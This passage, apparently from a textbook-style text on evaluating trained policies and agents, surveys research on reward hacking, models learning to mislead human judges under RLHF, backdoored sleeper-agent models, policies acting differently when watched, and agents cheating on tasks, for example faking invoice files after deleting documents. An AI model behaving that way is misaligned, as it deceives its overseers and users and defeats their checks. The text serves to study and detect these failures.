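Changing the environment also helps. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour recorded under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same. A choice of v that explains the behaviour in one environment will usually predict the wrong behaviour in the other. Amin and Singh show that a tester who can design the environments freely needs only a few. If the tester must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative remaining environment each time comes close to the best possible selection.

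These proofs assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward, allowing for the randomness bonus in Cao and colleagues' case, but a trained network may not do so. The CoinRun policy went right while its value estimates favoured the wall, so one reward may not explain everything it does.

### What the camera leaves out

A tester can choose the right situation and still not see what happened in it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person watched two short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The program then found a reward that would explain these choices and trained the policy on it. In one task, the policy fooled human judges by holding a simulated hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

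The trick works because a single camera gives little information about depth. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a hand 80 centimetres away looks 25% wider than the same hand at one metre. Viewers can easily miss this if they don't know how large the hand should look. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct a policy that exploits errors in a learned reward. But more feedback from the same camera angle might have reinforced the mistake here.

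Extra cameras still record only what is visible. Two grippers can look identical while one presses ten times as hard, which matters if they are holding something fragile, such as an egg. Video doesn't show the wear on a gear or the temperature of a motor, so a way of walking that will ruin a joint within a week can look fine in a one-minute clip. Video also doesn't show the policy's internal state, such as anything it has stored in memory. Engineers can measure some of these things with force sensors, temperature readings and inspections after long runs. In a simulator, a log of contact forces would have exposed the false grasp.

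Text logs can have gaps too. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the reward. It considers what happens when those people see only part of what the agent did. In one example, an agent can install software and switch off the error messages, and the viewer sees only the log. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have hidden a failed installation or never tried to install it.

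In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4, not trying is worth 0, and an openly reported failure is worth −2. A hidden failure is worse, at −3, because the user doesn't know about it. When the log is blank, the viewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, so they rate the run at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

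| What the agent does | True average | Average according to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.3 |

Training on the viewer's ratings therefore favours hiding the errors, unless the viewer thinks a run with a blank log is more than two-thirds likely to have failed, which would bring the rating below −2.

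Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J be a policy's true expected return, and J_obs its expected return as viewers would estimate it from the recordings. If E⁺ is the average amount by which viewers overestimate its runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds the policy that looks best, but this policy isn't optimal. Compared with an optimal policy that looks worse, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

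A rise in E⁺ of this kind is called *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better partly by making viewers overestimate it. The definition refers only to the viewers' errors and doesn't require an intention to deceive. A fall in E⁻ is called *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real performance to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

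One remedy is to account for what viewers could see when inferring the reward from their judgements. In four small tests with simulated viewers, this found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. The method requires knowing what viewers believe when they see each recording, which is hard to find out for real people.

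Watching a policy can't reveal information that the recordings don't contain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off its error messages, so feedback on logs can't show how much viewers mind the agent turning them off. Showing viewers the full list of commands would solve this more directly. If that takes too long for every run, people could check a few runs in full and judge the rest from the log.

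### When viewers' approval becomes the reward

Training on people's judgements can make a policy's mistakes harder to spot, even if viewers see everything and their skill doesn't change. Suppose viewers approve 10% of a language model's obvious mistakes and 80% of its subtle ones. If half of the mistakes are obvious, viewers approve 45% of all mistakes. Training on their approval makes obvious mistakes rarer. Once only a tenth of the mistakes are obvious, viewers approve 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 73% of them all. A team that measured its viewers' accuracy on an earlier version of the policy would therefore trust them too much.

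Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, and another to write programs. People judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses.

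| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Approval of all outputs, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, people did worse than chance.

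In a pilot study for the programming task, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, the model could write wrong programs that passed every test a judge wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Its code also became harder to read, so judges relied on tests even more. On the question task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

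People made more mistakes judging the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so careless judging doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model improved at the task, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

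The exact figures may not apply to current systems, because the experiment used 7-billion-parameter models, which were small even for 2024, and only ten people judged the programs. The judges were also short of time. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

The problem remains when an automatic detector replaces the human judge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of reward hacking, with a detector that could recognise only one of them. Penalising the runs it flagged eliminated that kind of hack, but the model used another kind on about 26% of runs. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. Anyone relying on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer hacked its reward.

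The researchers' remedy is to keep the detector out of the reward. They add two small sets of parameters to the model and let flagged runs change only one set, which they delete after training. This reduced hacking of every kind almost to zero, while the model's success rate on the puzzles rose about 16 percentage points above the starting model's. The researchers designed the detector's blind spot themselves, so the method still needs testing against unknown blind spots. A team can apply the same principle to human viewers by having some people judge only the finished policy and never using their verdicts in training.

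### Behaving differently during a test

A policy can respond to anything it observes, including signs that someone is watching. Suppose the garden robot's owner watches one run in ten and deducts 5 points if the robot steps on the flowers. With the fence in place, the careful route is worth 2 points and the route across the flowers is worth 4, or −1 after the deduction.

| Policy | Return when watched | Return when unwatched | Average |
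|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Always tramples | −1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Careful only when the owner is visible | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |

The third policy earns the most reward, and the robot would be careful in every run the owner watches. The robot can learn this policy without planning to deceive anyone, because training only has to link the owner's presence with lower rewards for trampling.

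Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a language model with this kind of split behaviour for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to Wen and colleagues, the model writes flawed programs when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. A test that never includes the trigger won't reveal this, and even 3,000 such runs without a failure would limit the failure rate only for prompts that lack the trigger. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, their model shows that ordinary tests can miss it, but is not evidence that ordinary training often produces it.

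One proposed remedy is a *probe*, a small software tool that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether something is wrong. On the planted behaviour, a probe ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. But when Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own models, which had come to mislead people through ordinary training, it did little better than guessing. A method that finds planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise during ordinary training.

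Testers can also make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The garden's owner could leave a camera running and go indoors. A company could review a random sample of an agent's real work as well as its test results, if users have agreed to this. If testers suspect that the agent is reacting to a particular cue, they can run the same task with and without it and compare the behaviour.

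### Testing an explanation

People who watch a policy tend to explain its behaviour, for example by saying that the CoinRun character wants the coin or that a frog is indecisive. These explanations can sound convincing even when no evidence rules out the alternatives.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain policies. These are the coloured overlays that often failed to help viewers in user studies. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

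They recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the policy has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour this produces. A tester can then change the game and check whether the policy behaves as predicted. They did this with versions of Atari games that let them move objects and alter the score.

In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that such policies aim the ball at gaps. If that idea were right, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location. This undermines the map as evidence that the policy aimed at gaps, but it doesn't prove that the policy never did, because the researchers measured the highlighting and not where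 the ball went. A more direct test would be to move the gap and count how often the ball goes through it.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the score on the screen. The researchers tried four changes to the displayed score, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The policy's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. The policy was sensitive to the score display, but the map didn't show how. People watching also mistakenly thought that the map highlighted enemies more when they were near the player. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero for all five enemies.

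Testers can treat explanations based on ordinary recordings in the same way. Raising the discount factor on Swimmer, for example, tested an explanation of the poor swimming that no video could have confirmed. If a language-model agent deletes a file, one viewer might say it misread the instructions and another that it was trying to free disk space. A tester could restart the run just before the deletion with plenty of free space and see whether the agent still deletes the file. Since the agent may act partly at random, the tester should repeat both versions several times.

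A change made in these experiments can affect more than the tester intended. Moving a character also changes its distance from every enemy, so a change in behaviour could have several causes. The new situation might also be so unlike anything in training that the tester can learn little from it about the policy's normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes work poorly on policies with memory, since the policy may still be responding to an earlier change. The tester should start each trial of such a policy from a fresh copy of the same saved state, including the policy's memory.

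## Can AI models do the watching?

To show that a policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of its runs, a tester needs about 3,000 clean rollouts. If each rollout is a one-minute video, watching them all takes 50 hours. An AI model could do this much faster and without fatigue, but it would help only if it detected real faults and didn't report false ones.

### Asking a model to criticise a video

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models could find faults in the behaviour of robots that had completed their task. For example, a robot might hand someone scissors with the points towards them, or open a cabinet so forcefully that it damages the hinge.

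The researchers sent the model up to 30 frames from each video, in order. They asked it to look for undesirable behaviour and explained that a video might show several faults or none. The prompt also included two example answers, one of them for a case where nothing was wrong.

They used 175 videos of 51 household tasks. In most of them, a person reproduced a robot's movements with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. The videos made up 114 test cases, each with an instruction, two videos of the same fault and one video of the task done well. People also listed the faults in each flawed video.

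The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-4V, as of January 2024. Its *recall*, the share of the listed faults it found, was 69%. Its *precision*, the share of its criticisms that described a real fault, was 62%. The researchers checked the criticisms by hand, so the model got credit for noticing a real fault that wasn't on the list.

Both figures come from the flawed videos only. The good videos revealed a much bigger problem:

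| Model | Flawed videos criticised | Good videos criticised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 106 of 114 | 107 of 114 |
| GPT-4V after people corrected it | 89 of 114 | 2 of 114 |

GPT-4V criticised good and flawed videos equally often, so the presence of criticism alone did not help a tester tell them apart. At this rate, 300 videos of a flawless robot would produce about 280 false alarms. Guan and colleagues point out that a system that revises a policy until the model stops finding faults would have no clear stopping point.

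Most of the mistakes were about events that never happened, and the researchers counted 116 of these in 262 criticisms. For the second row of the table, people told the model which of the events it had described were not in the video, and it revised its answer. Precision rose to 98%, but recall fell to 63% because the model tended to delete a criticism that contained an invented detail instead of correcting it. For example, if it had correctly reported spilt sauce but attributed it to a collision that never happened, it might have deleted the whole criticism.

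People did the part that was hardest for the model, so the 98% figure is not what an automatic system would achieve. Guan and colleagues suggest using specialised tools for this part, such as depth sensors to detect collisions or sound recordings to detect contact. Any mistakes by these tools would lower the precision.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of each flawed video instead of the frames. It found and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. This suggests that the model could identify what people would object to but couldn't reliably recognise what was happening in the frames. As the researchers acknowledge, the descriptions also made the task easier, because whoever wrote them had already picked out the important events.

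GPT-4V did better when it compared two videos. Given a good video and a flawed one, it picked the good one 96% of the time. But when both were good or both were flawed, it still ranked one above the other, describing one as perfect and the other as imperfect. A tester who used it to compare an old policy with a new one would always get a winner, even if the two behaved equally well. The tester could check for this by giving the model two recordings of the same policy and counting how often it reports a difference.

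The model was also less reliable at explaining faults than at finding them. Of the criticisms that described a real fault, 69% also identified the cause precisely enough for a robot to act on. In one trial, a robot took a spoon out of a jar and dripped pasta sauce on the counter. GPT-4V noticed the drips but didn't mention that the robot should have waited for the sauce to fall back into the jar. In response, the robot's control program moved the spoon along a different path, still without waiting.

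The exact percentages are a poor guide to newer models, but tests of those models should also include good videos. Without them, a recall of 69% and a precision of 62% would have looked like a promising start.

### Training a model to be a judge

A developer can also train a vision-language model specifically to judge videos. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, did this with 10,000 annotated pairs of videos and instructions. Their judge awards up to ten points:

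| What the judge scores | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 3 |
| Successful handling of objects | 2 |
| Obeying physics | 2 |
| Actions that match their outcomes | 1 |
| Consistency over time | 1 |
| Realistic contact | 1 |

The judge scores videos from a *world model*, which predicts what would happen if a robot took certain actions. This is somewhat different from judging real rollouts, because a generated video can show physically impossible events, such as a cup passing through a table.

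Wu and colleagues trained a smaller, faster model to imitate the judge and used its scores as a reward for improving the world model. The improved world model scored 8.52 on the original judge's scale, compared with 7.74 for the best alternative. But the smaller model was trained to imitate the same judge that measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The researchers describe the scores as a proxy, not a substitute for large-scale human evaluation. They also report that a different AI model and a small group of people who didn't know which system had made each video supported the main ranking.

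### Does it help to ask several times?

An AI judge may give different answers to the same question, so researchers sometimes ask it more than once. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used repeated ratings to calculate RDA's alignment rate, its score for following instructions. For each task, they trained policies from three random seeds and recorded five videos of each policy. They sent each video to GPT-4.1 four times with the instruction, and the model rated how well the video matched the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. They then averaged the ratings and rescaled the result to 0 to 1. Each method's score on a task therefore comes from 60 ratings of 15 videos.

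A large number of ratings can make a score look more certain than it is. The earlier formula for episodes and seeds shows why, with one more term. As before, B is the spread between seeds and W the spread between runs of the same policy. Q is the spread between ratings of the same video. With S seeds, E videos per policy and K ratings per video, the standard error is

√(B² / S + W² / (S × E) + Q² / (S × E × K))

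Suppose B, W and Q are all 0.1:

| Seeds | Videos per policy | Ratings per video | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.046 |

Repeating the question reduces only the last term, so even 100 ratings per video barely help here. Doubling the number of seeds helps much more. Repetition helps more when the judge is erratic. If Q were 0.3, four ratings instead of one would reduce the error from 0.100 to 0.074.

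Asking the judge again can't fix a mistake that it makes every time. If it consistently mistakes a kick for a push, all four ratings will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will make the result look reliable. Repeated ratings also can't reveal behaviour that the videos don't contain. Even if none of a policy's five videos shows a failure, the policy could still fail in up to 45% of its runs.

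Lee and colleagues also used a vision-language model, GPT-5, to design the rewards. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it gently to a target. Policies trained with other rewards sometimes kicked or threw the package, which still counted as success if the package reached the target. The system breaks the instruction into parts. GPT-5 watches recordings and scores each part from 0 to 1, with a written reason. The system then uses these reasons to revise the reward.

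The written reasons matter because an average can hide a fault here too. If a humanoid does the first three of four parts perfectly and then throws the package, its average is 0.75. A humanoid that does all four parts fairly well could have the same average but need a different correction.

The system trains policies on several candidate rewards at a time and keeps the one with the highest score, which tends to favour policies that the judge overrates. If eight policies behave equally well but the judge's errors raise some scores and lower others, the highest score will almost certainly go to a policy that the judge overrated. A tester should therefore score the winner again, preferably with a different judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings, which avoids relying on exactly the same model, although two models from the same company could share some errors.

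On the humanoid tasks, their system had a higher alignment rate than Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical results. The two had similar success rates, so the evidence of an improvement depends on the judge being right.

### Turning rollouts into a written summary

Someone deciding whether to use a policy may want to know its general habits, not just a list of faults. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to describe a policy's habits in writing. Their policies moved around small grids, doing tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The method has four steps:

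1. Run the policy for 50 episodes.
2. Use a program with fixed rules to describe in words what the policy observed and did at each step, such as "turn left".
3. Send these descriptions to GPT-4 Turbo, along with an explanation of the task, and ask for a summary of the policy's behaviour.
4. Generate ten summaries, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the one that is fifth closest to the average.

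The researchers chose the fifth because the summaries closest to the average tended to be too general, and those furthest away focused on particular situations. This method picks a fairly typical summary, which isn't necessarily the most accurate. If most of the ten summaries contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably will too.

The summaries captured some real patterns. One policy could see only a three-by-three area, and its summary described it moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning, keeping to the wall on its right. The summary of a policy that acted at random described unstructured behaviour, such as repeatedly opening and closing doors.

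To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch videos of the policies and write their own summaries. The automatic summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average, with half a mark for a partial match. By the same scoring, 82% of the points in the automatic summaries were correct. No student accepted the claim that one policy frequently checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares.

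The students had watched only about two minutes of video per policy, while the model had records of 50 episodes, so they could have rejected claims that were true of episodes they hadn't seen. They may also have accepted some claims too easily, because they read the model's claims before judging them. A tester could check many claims more reliably against the records. For example, to check a claim that a policy turns towards the nearest key, a program can count how often it does.

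In a user study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of full episodes and then saw two summaries of the same policy, one in writing and one made of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Asked which was better for understanding the policy's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the written summary. They also rated it higher for clarity, completeness and usefulness.

Some participants liked the written summaries because they didn't have to interpret the clips themselves. One said the summary explained why the policy sometimes turned at unexpected points. But the model received only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess. It could be as wrong as the idea that the CoinRun policy had learned to seek the coin. Readers may accept such a guess more readily because it appears next to accurate descriptions.

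The study also included a more objective test, in which each person saw summaries of three policies, either all in writing or all as clips, and tried to match each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and neither was significantly more accurate on any of the three questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The paper's abstract says the written summaries "match or surpass" the clips, but these results don't show that they surpass them. The results also don't prove that the two are equally good, since a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

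On the question about the short-sighted policy, people who read the written summary were significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate. As with other kinds of explanation, people's preferences and confidence were poor indicators of how well they understood the policy. However, the test was harder for people with written summaries, because people with clips could compare one video directly with another.

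The descriptions limit a written summary just as labels limit an ASQ-IT search. If the descriptions never mention flowers, the language model can't detect that the garden robot is trampling them.

### Reading a language-model agent's logs

The rollouts of many language-model agents are text, so an AI judge can read them without interpreting images, the step that caused most of GPT-4V's mistakes. These rollouts may include the commands the agent ran, the computer's responses and the agent's written reasoning.

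In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models that complete tasks by typing commands. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of such tasks. They did a light check for reward hacking and found two clear cases.

In one task, the agent was supposed to work out a secret key by analysing how a cipher behaved. Its program instead read the key from the cipher's code. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed fixing, but it submitted the program anyway.

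In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process. It then made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice figures by hand, although it was supposed to extract them from the documents.

Both runs scored 0, so the cheating didn't raise the model's score. But an agent that tries honestly and fails also scores 0. The score doesn't show whether the agent reported losing someone's documents or covered it up, a difference that would matter a great deal to that person. A tester who reads only the successful runs would miss both cases.

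It helps to record separately whether a run passed and whether the agent broke the rules:

| Result | Agent followed the rules | Agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Genuine success | The score is too high |
| Failed | Ordinary failure | The score is right, but the behaviour needs attention |

The two cases prove that this agent sometimes cheated. They don't show how often, because a light check can miss others.

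Cheating also makes a score harder to interpret when it works. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 30 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails the other 50. Its score depends on what the tester does with the 20:

| How the tester treats the 20 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| As passes | 50% |
| As failures | 30% |
| Leaves them out | 37.5% |

None of these scores necessarily shows how many tasks the agent could do without cheating. If it had been unable to cheat, it might have solved anywhere from none to all 20 of those tasks, so the answer could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The best solution is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run those tasks again. If that isn't possible, the tester should report the number of cheating runs and the score under each rule.

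An AI model can also check whether the tests are good. Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 training tasks automatically and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for problems. It judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to ensure that an agent had done the work, and that another 10.9% gave away the answer or the tests in the files the agent started with. It found no problem in 7.7%.

They then had the same model repair the tasks it could, and dropped the rest. Training on the repaired set gave 65.6% on one benchmark, compared with 59.8% for the original set. On a harder benchmark, the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The first result suggests that the model had found real problems, but it doesn't show that 76.4% was the right figure or that the repairs removed every weakness. To find out, a tester would need people to check a sample of the tasks.

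### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on an AI judge, a tester should compare its ratings with those of people who haven't seen the judge's ratings. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) give a detailed example in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 language models to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as start smoking. One AI model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. A different model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged how far each reply encouraged harmful behaviour or, in conversations about politics, agreed with the user's views. Because the judge was separate from the reward model, the trained models couldn't get good evaluations just by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

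The three researchers checked GPT-4.1 mini's scores against their own on 150 replies, 50 from each of three kinds of conversation. Each researcher rated every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it, how long that model had trained, or what score GPT-4.1 mini had given.

People also disagree with each other, so the researchers used agreement between people as the standard for the judge. They set aside one person's ratings, averaged the other two people's, and measured how well the first person and the judge each agreed with that average. They repeated this for each person.

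Their main measure was *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha values have the same meaning as Cohen's kappa values. For ratings on a numerical scale, disagreement is the average squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Alpha was 0.807 among people and 0.786 between the judge and people, so the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

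They also used *Spearman's correlation*, which measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies. Suppose a person rates four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but alpha is about 0.71 because the judge's ratings are always one point lower. On the real ratings, Spearman's correlation was 0.822 for people and 0.831 for the judge.

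The results for each kind of conversation show a weakness that the overall figures hide:

| Conversation | Alpha, people | Alpha, judge | Average rating, people | Average rating, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 0.723 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.796 | 0.640 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

The judge gave advice on risky actions much lower harm ratings than people did. Its alpha is higher overall than for either kind of advice, partly because combining the three kinds of conversation widens the range of ratings. A wider range raises alpha even if the judge is no more accurate. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore recommend using the judge to track changes during training, not to decide how safe a reply is.

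Their own analysis compares replies to users who wanted encouragement with replies to more cautious users. They argue that if the judge's ratings are always too low by the same amount, the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. But 142 of the 150 replies they checked went to users who wanted encouragement, so the check provides little evidence that the error is the same for both groups.

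There is also reason to expect the judge's error to differ between groups, because the scale starts at 1 and a judge can't rate a completely harmless reply too low. Suppose people rate one group 3.3 on average and the other 1.0, a gap of 2.3. If the judge rates them 2.5 and 1.0, the gap shrinks to 1.5, which could make a model's harmful behaviour look less selective than it is.

All three human raters also wrote the paper, and people who design a study together may agree more than outsiders would. The researchers checked the reward judge only against another AI model, and the two agreed poorly. The 0.786 therefore applies only to one judge doing one task with short text replies. A team that wanted to use the same model to judge robot videos or long logs would have to check it again on those.

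An AI judge, like a human viewer, can become less accurate as training changes the policy. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor indicator of how well it worked during training. A team should therefore repeat the human check on the finished policy.

Agreement scores don't show how many faults a judge misses. To estimate that, people need to look at some of the runs it approved. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 logs and flags 50. People read all 50 and find that 40 contain a real fault. They also read 100 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find faults in two:

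| Logs | Number | Read by people | Faults found | Estimated faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 950 | 100 | 2 | 19 |

The judge therefore caught about 40 of 59 faults, or 68%. Someone who read only the flagged logs would see that 80% of the alarms were real but would miss the other 19 faults. The estimate of 19 is rough because it is based on only two faults found in 100 approved logs. Even if people had found none, up to about 3% of the 950 approved logs, or 28, could still contain one. The judge reduces the number of logs people read from 1,000 to 150, but the team should keep reading a random sample of the logs the judge approves.
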